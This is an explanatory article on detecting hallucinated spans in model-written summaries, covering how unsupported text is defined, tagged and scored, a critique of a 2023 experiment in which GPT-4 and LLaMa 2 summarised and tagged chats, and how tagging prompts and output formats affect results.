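# Can a language model find the unsupported parts of its own summaries, and does explaining step by step help?

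## What counts as unsupported text in a summary, and how tags are scored

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise news articles, reports and meetings. The summaries usually read well, but some contain statements that the original document does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. In *RAGTruth*, a collection of model-written texts with human labels, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found at least one hallucination in about 30 per cent of news summaries by six models from 2023.

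A language model, perhaps the one that wrote the summary, could mark the passages that lack support so that a reader can check those first. To judge how good the marks are, we need a definition of "unsupported" and a way to score them, and both involve choices that change the results.

### One summary, three kinds of unsupported text

Take an invented news item:

> The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because of a strike over pay. The operator refunded 4,000 tickets. The tower reopened on Wednesday.

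Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> A strike over pay closed the Eiffel Tower on Monday. The tower, which opened in 1889, reopened on Thursday. The operator refunded tickets and apologised to visitors.

"Thursday" contradicts the source. The apology is an invention. The date 1889 is correct, but nobody could learn it from the news item.

Text is *faithful* if the source supports it and *factual* if it is true in the world. The opening date is factual but not faithful. Even text that contradicts the source can be factual. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which water has a smell according to the passage but is odourless according to the summary. A summary that repeated the passage's mistake would be faithful but false.

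A hallucination in a summary is usually defined as a span, meaning one or more consecutive words, that the input document does not support. This definition comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The paper separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information from elsewhere. The labelling prompt in *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) has plainer categories for contradictions, for names or other references absent from the source, and for unsupported additions.

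Paraphrase does not count as hallucination, and neither does anything a reader can infer from the document. If the document says a tower closed on Monday and reopened on Wednesday, the summary can say it was closed on Tuesday. People also make mistakes when judging inferences. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a source in which an illness affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. A model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". The example comes from a revision of RAGTruth's labels, which marked hallucinated spans in 676 texts where the first annotators had marked none.

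Researchers disagree about how to treat true additions such as the 1889 date. Maynez and colleagues would accept them when they improve the summary, although over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong. Niu and colleagues count them as hallucinations, with an extra label for those that may be true, since models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date. Bao and colleagues class them as "benign" and have a separate "questionable" class for passages on which people disagree.

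The strict rule seems better for tagging. A checker with only the source cannot confirm the date, and a reader who sees the tag can still decide to keep the date. So "hallucination" here covers all three passages in the example.

An *omission* is information in the source that the summary leaves out, such as the number of refunded tickets. Every summary omits things, and an omission has no words to tag, so *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) records omissions with a special tag at the end of the summary. Models confuse omissions with unsupported text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gave models a source and another system's summary and told them to check only facts present in the summary, but they still reported missing details as errors. Dropping a qualifier is a borderline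 case. If "may reopen" becomes "will reopen", the summary contains an unsupported word, which can be tagged.

### Words, spans, sentences or the whole summary

A tag can attach to a piece of text of any size. For the example, correct tagging looks like this:

| Unit | What gets the tag |
|---|---|
| Word | which, opened, in, 1889, Thursday, apologised, to, visitors |
| Span | "which opened in 1889"; "Thursday"; "apologised to visitors" |
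| Sentence | The second and third sentences |
| Whole summary | The summary |

Word tags are the most exact and the easiest to count, but they separate words that make a claim only together. The word "to", for example, is not unsupported on its own. Spans keep each error in one piece, which an editor needs to fix it, but careful people can disagree about where a span begins and ends. One would mark "Thursday" and another "reopened on Thursday", and neither is wrong.

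Some errors have no natural location. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give a summary in which Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin are "both 39 years old", but in the source Armstrong is 38. The error could be "both", "39" or the whole phrase.

Sentence tags avoid most boundary disputes, but they put the true date and the wrong day under a single mark and cast doubt on the tower's reopening, which did happen. A tag on the whole summary shows only that it contains an error. People agree more about large units. In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed 91.8 per cent of the time on whole texts and 78.8 per cent on spans.

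Other formats don't rely on the summary's exact wording. A checker can split the summary into short separate claims ("The tower reopened on Thursday") and judge each one. Peisakhovsky and colleagues prefer a written description of each error, such as "The summary says Thursday, but the source says Wednesday." A description can express any error, including the one about the astronauts' ages. But two people will describe the same error differently, so scoring needs a judge to match descriptions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, as the judge and compared its matches with human ones. Its precision was 0.95 and its recall was 0.92 (both measures are defined below).

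### Who tags whose text

In *self-tagging*, a model writes a summary and tags it in the same answer. In *self-review*, the model tags its finished summary in a separate request. In *cross-review*, it tags a summary written by a different model or by a person.

Most published figures come from cross-review because researchers can test any new model on the same human-labelled summaries. When a model writes its own summaries, people have to label each new one. Vakharia and colleagues built a model that summarises and tags together, so there were no correct tags for its new summaries to compare with the model's. They planned to check a tenth of the test set by hand.

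There are reasons to separate self-tagging from self-review even when the same model does both. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for reviewing in a fresh session, because the instructions and earlier reasoning in the original session make the model more likely to approve its own work. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) likewise see a conflict of roles when a model evaluates what it generated.

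The measured difference is small so far. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analyses Song's data, in which a model reviewed 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors. On F1, a measure explained below, the fresh session scored 28.6 per cent and the original session 27.1 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. The fresh-session reviewer received only the finished work, with no source document, so the result applies only loosely to summaries.

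Without the news item, a checker would see nothing wrong with "Thursday" and could only judge whether the summary is plausible.

### Reasons before the tags, or after them

A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before it commits to an answer. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense, with the model comparing source and text before it lists the unsupported spans. An *explanation after the fact* can look identical on the page, but the model writes it after the tags, so it cannot affect them.

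Let x stand for everything the model has in front of it when it starts tagging (instruction, source and summary), r for the reasons and t for the tags. Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of a full answer splits up according to the order:

Reasons first: p(r, t | x) = p(r | x) × p(t | x, r)

Tags first: p(t, r | x) = p(t | x) × p(r | x, t)

The tags depend on the explanation only if the model writes the explanation first. If it tags first, the tags depend only on x, which includes the request for an explanation and so might shift the tags a little. For example, the model might miss "Thursday" while tagging, then note in its explanation that the source has Wednesday. It can't tag the error at that point unless the instruction lets it go back and revise.

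An explanation written after the answer may also repeat the answer's mistake. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) cites 2023 work by Zhang and colleagues, in which models that started with a wrong answer tended to produce explanations that fitted it.

A prompt's label is therefore a poor guide to whether the model reasons before it tags. Vakharia and colleagues included "Let's think step by step" in their prompt, but the model wrote the summary first, then the tags, then the explanation. Reasoning models, by contrast, are trained to produce a long chain of thought before the visible answer, so they have already reasoned even when the answer opens with tags.

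### Scoring the tags

Suppose a model marks two spans in the example, "reopened on Thursday" and "apologised to visitors", but misses the 1889 date. This is a realistic failure, because Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the errors their models most often overlooked were added facts that are true but not in the source.

Dong and colleagues and Su and colleagues both describe the standard method, which compares character positions. Let G be the set of character positions inside the human-marked spans and P the set inside the model's spans. P ∩ G is the set of positions in both, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of characters in it.

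Precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|

Recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|

Span-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Including the spaces inside each span, the human marks cover 20 + 8 + 22 = 50 characters and the model's marks cover 20 + 22 = 42. Both sets cover "Thursday" and "apologised to visitors", which total 30 characters.

Precision = 30 / 42 = 0.71

Recall = 30 / 50 = 0.60

Span-F1 = 0.65

Low precision makes readers spend time checking supported text, while low recall leaves errors unmarked. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a tagger with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 scores 0.64, the same as one with the figures reversed, though a hospital and a newsletter might prefer different taggers.

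Plain accuracy, the share of characters with the right label, can be high even for a tagger that marks nothing. In the example summary, 115 of the 165 characters are supported, so such a tagger is 70 per cent accurate. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, report that hallucinations take up only 2.9 per cent of the characters in RAGTruth's test summaries, so marking nothing there is 97 per cent accurate, with a recall of zero.

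Vakharia and colleagues' results show this effect. Given the source dialogue and one of their prompts, GPT-4 tagged errors in other models' summaries with an accuracy of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.36. In their labelled data as a whole, 92.6 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) had no error tag, so a response that tagged nothing would probably have been more accurate.

F1 can drop sharply over small differences in boundaries, especially on short spans. If "Thursday" were the only error and the model marked "reopened on Thursday", it would score only 0.57 despite having found the mistake. Dong and colleagues note that a one-token shift can lower the score from 1.0 to 0.2. In *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), GPT-5-mini tagged texts by other systems, with the evidence supplied. Its marks overlapped 75 per cent of the human-marked spans, but those that ran too long were on average 23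 words longer than the human ones.

Scoring by larger units hides this problem and raises the tagger's score. The model in the example gets a perfect score by sentence because it marked something in both faulty sentences, even though it missed the date. A tagger that marked every word would get an F1 of 0.47 by character and 0.80 by sentence. Huang and Lane report 0.495 by span and 0.726 by sentence for GPT-5-mini on summaries, so the higher figure partly reflects an easier test.

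The last choice is how to combine results from many summaries. Su and colleagues pool the characters of the whole dataset and compute one F1. Another option is to score each summary separately and average the scores, but this requires a rule for summaries without errors, where the formula divides by zero. The natural rule gives 1 if the tagger marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. If nine summaries in ten have no errors, a tagger that never marks anything would average 0.9 under this rule, while its pooled score would be 0.

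This probably explains most of a large gap between published scores. LettuceDetect, a small model built for tagging, has an F1 of 0.446 on RAGTruth's summaries in Dong and colleagues' comparison and 0.695 in Huang and Lane's. Huang and Lane average over texts and, judging by their figures for clean texts, seem to give a tagger credit for tagging nothing in them. About 70 per cent of RAGTruth's news summaries are clean, so a tagger that never tagged anything would score roughly 0.70 under that method.

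## The 2023 experiment that had models summarise and tag in one answer

In December 2023, Vakharia and six colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz tested the simplest form of self-tagging. They gave GPT-4 and LLaMa 2, then among the best models from OpenAI and Meta, a chat conversation and asked for a short summary with a tag on every word. They concluded that the models wrote better summaries when they also had to tag them, and that adding a request for a step-by-step explanation made no significant difference.

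Neither conclusion shows how well the models tagged, because the researchers never checked whether the right words had been tagged. They scored only the summaries, by counting the words each shared with a human-written one. The order of the answer is also a problem, because the prompt asked for the summary before the tags and explanation.

### The conversations and the six tags

The conversations come from SAMSum, which Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) describe in *SAMSum Corpus*. They found no existing collection that resembled messenger chats, so they had linguists invent 16,369 conversations like their own everyday ones, with gossip, arrangements to meet, slang and typing errors. Language experts then wrote one short summary of each, in the third person and with the speakers' names. Two linguists checked 50 of the conversations, and both accepted 94 per cent as realistic chats that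 someone could sensibly summarise.

Vakharia and colleagues needed summaries that contained errors, so they took them from *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021), which tested a training method meant to make dialogue summaries more faithful. Tang and colleagues had six models summarise 100 SAMSum conversations, and people judged the resulting 600 summaries. The models were BART, Pegasus and T5, which are older and much smaller than GPT-4, and a retrained version of each. Vakharia and colleagues write that they annotated 600 conversations, but they almost certainly mean these 600 summaries.

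The earlier labels recorded only which kinds of error a summary contained. Six annotators now went through the summaries word by word and marked where the errors were, using six tags:

| Tag | Meaning | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Wrong person or pronoun | "Darlene asked Mohit" for "Mohit asked Darlene" | 212 |
| OB | Wrong object | "spoon" for "glass" | 25 |
| C | Wrong date, time or place | "1767" for "1776" | 131 |
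| N | Less common errors, such as wrong tense | "went" for "will go" | 124 |
| M | Missing information, marked once at the end | | 386 |
| O | No error | | 10,930 |

Vakharia and colleagues report a total of 10,930 tokens, 92.6 per cent of them without errors. Their counts fit better if 10,930 is the number of error-free tokens, as in the table. The five error tags add up to 878, which makes the total 11,808, and 10,930 is 92.6 per cent of that.

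Nearly half of the 878 error tags are M, so only 492 mark actual words, less than one per summary. These are few examples for training a tagger, and only 25 of the tags are for wrong objects. The paper does not report how often the annotators agreed with each other.

The tags also cover something slightly different from unsupported text. Tang and colleagues define most of their error types by comparing the model's summary with the human-written one, and Vakharia and colleagues keep that wording. Taken literally, these definitions would count a detail as an error if it is in the conversation but conflicts with a careless human summary. But Tang's annotators could also see the conversation, so this may not have happened often.

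A bigger gap is the lack of a tag for pure invention. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Thursday" would get a C, but "apologised to visitors" doesn't replace the right person, object or date with a wrong one, so an annotator would have to tag it N or leave it untagged.

### What the models had to do

In the baseline prompt, Vakharia and colleagues asked for a summary of "exactly 10 to 15 words". They tried the prompt with no worked example (zero-shot), with one (one-shot) and with several, taking the examples from SAMSum.

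The tagging prompt asked for a summary of the same length, listed the six tags and told the model to put one on each word of its summary. It also included a worked example based on a conversation in which Hannah wants Betty's phone number. Amanda can't find it and suggests asking Larry. Hannah would rather Amanda texted him, but Amanda tells her to do it herself. The example summary ends with "Amanda will text Larry", which is wrong, so "Amanda" gets a W.

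The example summary in the prompt is almost word for word a BART summary that Tang and colleagues use to illustrate errors. It is also 20 words long, which doesn't match the length specified in the prompt.

A third version added an explanation to the worked example. The explanation began with "Let's think step by step", went through the conversation and showed why "Amanda" was wrong. The models then received a new conversation and had to fill in the headings for summary, tags and explanation, in that order. The new conversation stayed in the prompt, so the models could refer to it while tagging their own summaries.

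Vakharia and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMa 2 (trained it further) on 400 of the annotated examples. The summaries from the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, hardly changed, and the two smaller versions failed to produce summaries. The researchers blame the small dataset and the compression they needed to fit the model on one graphics processor.

### What ROUGE measures

The only score in this experiment is ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, here the one in SAMSum. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

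Researchers usually report ROUGE as an F1, the same combination of precision and recall as for tags. If the summary has a words, the reference has b words and they share m, then precision is m / a, recall is m / b, and

ROUGE-1 = 2m / (a + b)

Gliwa and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Paul asks Cindy which flowers to buy, and the reference summary is "Paul will buy red roses following Cindy's advice." One model wrote "Paul and Cindy don't like red roses", which is false. Another wrote "Paul asks Cindy what color flowers should buy", which is clumsy but right.

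The scoring software counts "Cindy's" and "don't" as two words each, so the reference has nine words and each summary has eight. The false summary shares four words with the reference (Paul, Cindy, red, roses) and scores 8 / 17 = 0.47. The correct one shares three (Paul, Cindy, buy) and scores 6 / 17 = 0.35.

These are the results that Vakharia and colleagues report, without a fourth score that is almost identical to ROUGE-L:

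| Condition | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| LLaMa 2, fine-tuned | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Zero-shot, summary only | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| One-shot, summary only | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| One-shot, summary and tags | 0.469 | 0.184 | 0.359 |
| One-shot, summary, tags and explanation | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The last four rows of the table have no model name. They may be for GPT-4, since the first two are for LLaMa 2, but Vakharia and colleagues write that they ran the tagging prompt on both models and that both improved. The table has only one set of tagging scores, so a reader can't check that both did. It also leaves out the number of test conversations and the margin of error.

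The rise from 0.40 to 0.469 probably reflects a real change in the wording of the summaries, since all three scores rose by more than the differences among the other rows. A change in wording doesn't necessarily mean the summaries became more faithful.

### Why a higher ROUGE score may not mean fewer errors

ROUGE is a poor guide to faithfulness, and it seems especially poor for chats. Gliwa and colleagues had two linguists rate model-written summaries from −1 (poor) to 1 (good). Summaries of chats had a higher average ROUGE-1 than summaries of news articles (0.44 against 0.40) but a much lower average rating (−0.50 against 0.18). ROUGE-1 also correlated less strongly with the ratings for chats (0.32) than for news (0.47).

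Those ratings were for overall quality. In *ED-FAITH*, Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li (2022) compared several automatic scores with human ratings of faithfulness, using the same summaries that Vakharia and colleagues annotated. The correlation for ROUGE-1 was only 0.25.

The original figures from Tang and colleagues illustrate such a weak correlation. BART had a higher ROUGE-1 than Pegasus, 0.517 against 0.480. But people rated Pegasus as more faithful, 6.3 out of 10 against 5.5, and they found a wrong person or pronoun in 37 per cent of BART's summaries and 25 per cent of Pegasus's. BART's ROUGE-1 is also higher than any in the table above, so ROUGE alone would rank it first.

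Vakharia and colleagues write in their introduction that ROUGE does not track faithfulness, but they used it anyway, perhaps because SAMSum supplies reference summaries and the alternative was to label the new summaries by hand. That wouldn't have been a huge job, since a hundred summaries of 15 words come to 1,500 words, and the annotators had already labelled nearly eight times that many tokens.

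Such labels would have shown how many errors the models made under each prompt and how many of those errors they tagged. ROUGE can't show either. A model could have put O on every word, or scattered the tags at random, and its ROUGE score would have been the same. The paper does score GPT-4's tags on other models' summaries, but in a separate experiment with its own prompts.

### What the order of the answer rules out

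If the models kept to the order in the printed template, the tags couldn't explain the better summaries, even if they had been scored and were excellent. Tags written after the summary can't affect it, just as reasons written after the tags can't affect the tags. The ROUGE scores would have been the same if every answer had been cut off right after the summary.

So any gain must come from the prompt, which differed between the conditions in several ways at once. Vakharia and colleagues think that building hallucination detection into the model's thinking improves its work. Similarly, a list of typical errors in the prompt might well help the model get names and dates right. If so, the list might work just as well without any request for tags, but nobody tested this.

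The worked example could also be responsible. It has three short, plain sentences full of names, like many SAMSum summaries. The one-shot baseline also had an example, but the paper doesn't show which one, and without tags there was no reason to pick a summary with a mistake in it.

Length may matter as well. The reference summaries average about 23 words, according to the dataset statistics in Tang and colleagues, so a summary of 10 to 15 words can't match them fully. As an invented example, a 12-word summary that shares 7 words with a 23-word reference has a ROUGE-1 of 14 / 35 = 0.40. If the 20-word example led the model to write 20 words, of which 10 matched, the score would be 20 / 43 = 0.47. That would reproduce the whole gain, even though a smaller share of the summary's words match. The paper doesn't report how long the model's summaries were.

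A better comparison would use the same worked example in every condition and change only the request for tags. A second comparison could list the error types without asking for tags, to test whether that warning alone is enough.

### What is left of the result on explanations

Adding the explanation changed ROUGE-1 from 0.469 to 0.46 and ROUGE-2 from 0.184 to 0.19. Vakharia and colleagues describe this as no significant improvement, although they don't report a statistical test. Differences this small are very weak evidence of a change in summary quality. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) estimated that the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement was close to zero for pairs of systems separated by the small ROUGE gaps common in practice.

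The argument from order applies even more strongly here. The explanation came last, so it could not change the summary or the tags. The experiment did test whether including an explanation in the worked example, and asking for another at the end, changes how the model writes the summary. This made little or no difference to the word overlap.

The opposite result was possible, because explanations in a prompt can affect a model's answer even when the model writes its own explanation afterwards. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested this on questions about short texts. On one set of invented puzzles, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 72 per cent right when the examples in its prompt had no explanations. It got 81 per cent when explanations followed the answers, both in the examples and in its own output, and 87 per cent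 when they came before the answers. On the other two datasets, explanations after the answer barely changed the model's accuracy, while explanations before the answer raised it by about 5 and 6 points.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the best-known work on chain of thought, found an even sharper difference. LaMDA, a Google model, solved 6.5 per cent of school mathematics problems without reasoning, 14.3 per cent when it reasoned before answering and 6.1 per cent when it reasoned afterwards. Wei and colleagues included the last condition to test whether the model used the reasoning or whether the worked solutions in the prompt simply made useful knowledge easier for it to access. For tracking coin flips, the corresponding figures were 49.0, 99.6 and 50.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

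Tagging a short summary may take fewer steps than solving mathematics or coin-flip problems, so we shouldn't expect gains as large. But given these experiments, the 2023 result is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help with tagging. Vakharia and colleagues tested the arrangement in which reasoning is least likely to help, and then measured the part of the answer that it couldn't affect.

For a fair test, the model would have to write the summary, then the explanation, then the tags, and people would have to label the new summaries so that the tags could be scored. Putting the explanation first would instead test whether reasoning about the conversation leads to a better summary. Later studies compare tags with and without prior reasoning, mostly on text written by other models.

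Vakharia and colleagues also suggest that explanations make answers easier to interpret and "hence more reliable", but they didn't test this with readers. An explanation that supports a wrong tag could make the answer less reliable, because it gives the reader a reason to believe the mistake.

### A model that produces a word and a tag together

In the last part of the paper, Vakharia and colleagues try a different approach to self-tagging. They worried that a separate tagger can only infer what happened inside the model that wrote the summary, so they modified BART to produce both the summary and the tags.

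BART reads the whole conversation and then writes the summary one token at a time. At each step t it computes a list of numbers, the hidden state h_t, which represents the conversation and the summary so far. An ordinary BART has one output layer that turns h_t into a probability for every possible next token. The new version has a second layer beside it that turns the same h_t into a probability for each of the six tags:

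word probabilities = softmax(W_s h_t + b_s)

tag probabilities = softmax(W_f h_t + b_f)

Here W_s, W_f, b_s and b_f are numbers the model learns in training, and softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The hope was that a tag computed from the same state as the word would reflect the model's actual reasons for choosing that word.

In this design, the model produces one tag per token, so the tags can't become misaligned with the words, as they easily do when a model writes them in a separate list. Even the paper's own illustration of an ideal output has seven words but only six tags.

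But the model has to choose each tag before it has written the rest of the sentence. In "Amanda will text Larry", "Amanda" is wrong only because of the words that follow. If the sentence had continued with "can't find the number", "Amanda" would have been correct. A tagger that reads the finished summary can use the whole sentence, while the joint model would have to predict the error from the words so far. It is also unclear why the model would write a wrong word if its hidden state already contained a clear sign that the word was wrong.

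Vakharia and colleagues planned to train the tag layer first, on the annotated summaries, and then the whole model on SAMSum, with an objective that combined both tasks. SAMSum's human-written summaries have no tags, and the researchers don't explain what the tag layer was supposed to learn from them. If they treated every human-written word as correct, the second phase would have taught the model to tag almost nothing.

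In the reported results, the joint model scored 0.4 higher on ROUGE than the other models. The scale is presumably 0 to 100, which would make the gain tiny. The results include no precision, recall or F1 for the joint model's tags, and nothing from the planned manual check.

The paper includes one of the joint model's summaries as an example of output with more facts than the human-written one. In the conversation, B is "pretty sure" of being busy the next afternoon, when A wants company on a trip to the animal shelter to get a puppy. They chat about the dog, but B never agrees to come. The joint model's summary correctly adds that A's son will name the puppy Lemmy, after his dead hamster. But it also contains the sentence "B will go with her to the animal shelter tomorrow afternoon", as does the summary by the ordinary BART. The tags were meant to catch this kind of error, but the paper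 shows the example without them.

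## Writing the tagging instruction: labels, format and order

In a separate experiment, Vakharia and colleagues had GPT-4 tag summaries by older models and compared its tags with the human ones. GPT-4 could see the conversation, so this was cross-review with the source. They went through nine versions of the prompt, and F1 rose from 0.36 for the second to 0.71 for the ninth. The versions are good examples of what can go wrong in a tagging prompt, but the test was too small to show which changes helped.

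### Nine prompts and eleven errors

In the first prompt, the researchers named the six tags, gave one example and asked for a string with one tag per word. For "The tower reopened on Thursday", the right string would be O O O O C. GPT-4 repeatedly returned the wrong number of tags, and if a string is one tag short, nobody can tell which word is missing its tag. The researchers could score the output for only 10 per cent of the data.

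The second prompt put each tag beside its word, which fixed the lengths. The table shows the five versions with published scores. The paper gives only rates, but the numbers of hits and false alarms can be calculated from them.

| Prompt | Main changes | Errors found, of 11 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tags beside words, two examples | 6 | 16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | More informative examples with explanations, separate step for missing information | 11 | 30 | 0.42 |
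| 6 | Descriptions of the tags, rewritten explanations | 9 | 12 | 0.56 |
| 8 | No explanations | 7 | 6 | 0.58 |
| 9 | More precise descriptions | 10 | 7 | 0.71 |

Every recall in these five rows is a multiple of 1/11 and every accuracy is a multiple of 1/196, which fits a test set of 196 tokens with 11 errors. Prompt 2, for example, has a recall of 0.545, or 6/11. Its precision of 0.273 means that 6 of the 22 tokens it marked were errors and 16 were false alarms. Adding the 5 errors it missed gives 21 mislabelled tokens, so 175 of 196 were labelled correctly, which matches the published accuracy of 0.893. The other rows add up in the same way. Larger totals, such as 22 errors in 392 tokens, would also fit, but only if every count in the table were even, which would be quite a coincidence.

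The annotated summaries average about 20 tokens, so the whole series probably rests on about ten summaries.

Vakharia and colleagues conclude that explanations often misled the model. They base this on a two-point rise in F1 when they removed the explanations between prompt 6 and prompt 8. Without them, GPT-4 found 7 errors instead of 9 and raised 6 false alarms instead of 12. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for recall overlap heavily, running from 0.52 to 0.95 with explanations and from 0.35 to 0.85 without (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The drop in false alarms is more suggestive, but one or two difficult summaries could account for much of it.

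People had written these explanations into the prompt, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model tags better after reasoning of its own.

The evidence for describing the tags is a little stronger. Only the descriptions changed between prompts 8 and 9, and GPT-4 found three more errors and raised one more false alarm. But the researchers seem to have tested all the prompts on the same few summaries, and the prompt that does best of several on such a small test will usually do worse on new text.

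### Which labels to ask for

Six tags are probably more than the task needs. With prompt 9, GPT-4's most frequent mistake was to confuse W (wrong person) with C (wrong date, time or place). These confusions probably didn't lower the F1 of 0.71, because the misses and false alarms add up to exactly the number of wrong tokens in all five rows. If the scoring had required the right type, each confusion would have counted as both a miss and a false alarm, and the sum would have been larger.

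People also find it difficult to classify errors. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues had two medical students mark errors in summaries of hospital stays, using eleven labels such as "unsupported medication" and "contradicted fact". On 100 summaries written by doctors, the F1 overlap between the spans the students marked was 0.48 when labels were ignored and 0.25 when they had to match.

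GPT-4, given the hospital notes, did much worse on the same summaries. Its best F1 was 0.20 for the spans alone and 0.075 when the type also had to be right. It found slightly more errors when the prompt asked for types: recall rose from 0.16 to 0.21, though precision fell from 0.23 to 0.20. A list of types may work as a checklist, even if the model doesn't assign the types reliably.

The best F1 for spans on 100 model-written summaries was 0.16. GPT-4 was reviewing its own work in 60 of these, but the published scores combine them with summaries by Llama 2.

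Other labels cover passages that are neither clearly supported nor clearly wrong. Bao and colleagues use "questionable" when a summary changes a train's delay from 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours", and "benign" when it adds something harmless, such as President Biden's first name.

These labels represent borderline cases more accurately, but they make agreement harder. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.75 for the consistent and "unwanted" (clearly bad) classes, 0.68 when benign cases counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class.

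The line between "benign" and "unwanted" is particularly hard to draw. One summary calls *Finding Dory* a film, which the passage never states outright, and the human label is "benign". Another summary says "cases of the disease" where the passage gives the number of confirmed cases in China and more than two dozen other countries as of February 2020, and the human label is "unwanted". Both additions are true, and most readers would infer them.

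The prompt should probably leave out a "benign" label, since applying it requires guessing what readers will accept. An "unsure" label for questionable passages seems more useful. Without rerunning the check, a hospital could treat those passages as errors and a newsletter could ignore them. A model could apply the label to every difficult passage, though, so the share of "unsure" tags is worth watching.

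### Three ways to mark the text

The same correct answer looks like this in three common formats:

| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Tags beside words | `The/O tower/O reopened/O on/O Thursday/C` |
| Tags around spans | `The tower reopened on <error>Thursday</error>.` |
| List of quoted spans (JSON) | `[{"text": "Thursday"}]` |

Tags beside words need a label for every word, and nearly all of the labels are O. They also split an error like "apologised to visitors" into three separate decisions, so the model can mark "apologised" and leave the other two words unmarked.

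Hegselmann and colleagues marked spans with HTML-like tags. With this format, the model must copy the whole summary, and GPT-4 sometimes corrected typos as it copied. The researchers had to match the altered sentences to the originals before they could locate the tags. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models also corrected false statements. That would be worse here, because a model that changed "Thursday" to "Wednesday" would leave no error to mark. Software can catch any change by removing the tags and comparing the copy with the original.

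A list of quoted spans avoids the full copy, but each quotation has to match the summary exactly for software to find it. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.3 quoted "Saint - Gaudens" as "Saint-Gaudens", without the spaces around the hyphen, and the search failed. Also, if "Thursday" appears twice in a summary and only one is wrong, the quotation alone doesn't show which. The prompt can ask for the occurrence number too, but then the model has to count.

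Semin and colleagues compared formats on four tasks, none of which was checking summaries. These are the F1 scores for GPT-5-mini, counted over characters and ignoring the type of each span:

| Format | Translation errors | Grammar errors | Names | Word patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags around spans | 27.5 | 41.3 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Quoted spans | 26.7 | 26.3 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| Quoted spans with occurrence number | 27.8 | 30.9 | 83.0 | 76.4 |
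| Character positions | 19.0 | 9.2 | 43.3 | 48.8 |

Finding translation errors is the task most like checking a summary, because the model compares a text with its source and marks a few mistakes. On this task, tagging and quoting work about equally well. The occurrence number can help a lot on the word-pattern task, which the researchers designed to contain many repeats. Character positions work badly on every task because models read text in tokens and can only estimate where a character falls. The spans often start or end in the middle of a word.

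Quoting gives a shorter answer than tagging, but the difference is small for a short text. Semin and colleagues estimate the answer's length from the text's length n, the number of spans m and the spans' average length l, with both lengths in characters. With their templates, tagging takes about n + 28m characters and quoting about 13 + m(29 + l). The Eiffel Tower summary has 165 characters and three errors totalling 50 characters, so tagging would take about 249 characters and quoting about 150.

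Many systems can force a model to produce valid JSON, but this doesn't guarantee that the quotation inside it is accurate. Semin and colleagues built a stricter method called LogitMatch. The model must start a quotation with a token that occurs in the text, then either continue with what comes next in the text or close the quotation. This prevents altered quotations, but if the quoted words appear more than once in the text, it is still unclear which occurrence is meant. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, so the researchers could not use it with GPT-5-mini.

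Tags around spans seem the best default for summaries. The model has only a short text to copy, repeated phrases cause no confusion, and a person can read the result without any software. Quoted spans make more sense for long texts or when a program has to process the output.

### Rules and examples

Hegselmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 most of the guidelines they had written for the students. The most useful rule is to mark the smallest span that someone would have to replace to get a correct, grammatical statement. If a summary mentions the wrong examination, only its name needs a tag. If the patient had no examination at all, the tag also has to cover the verb, since no other name would make the sentence true.

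Each tagged span covers one error, so two invented drugs joined by "and" get two tags. A repeated error gets a tag each time it appears. The guidelines also allow general medical advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, even if the notes don't contain it. That exception suits letters to patients, but a checker of news summaries should tag such additions.

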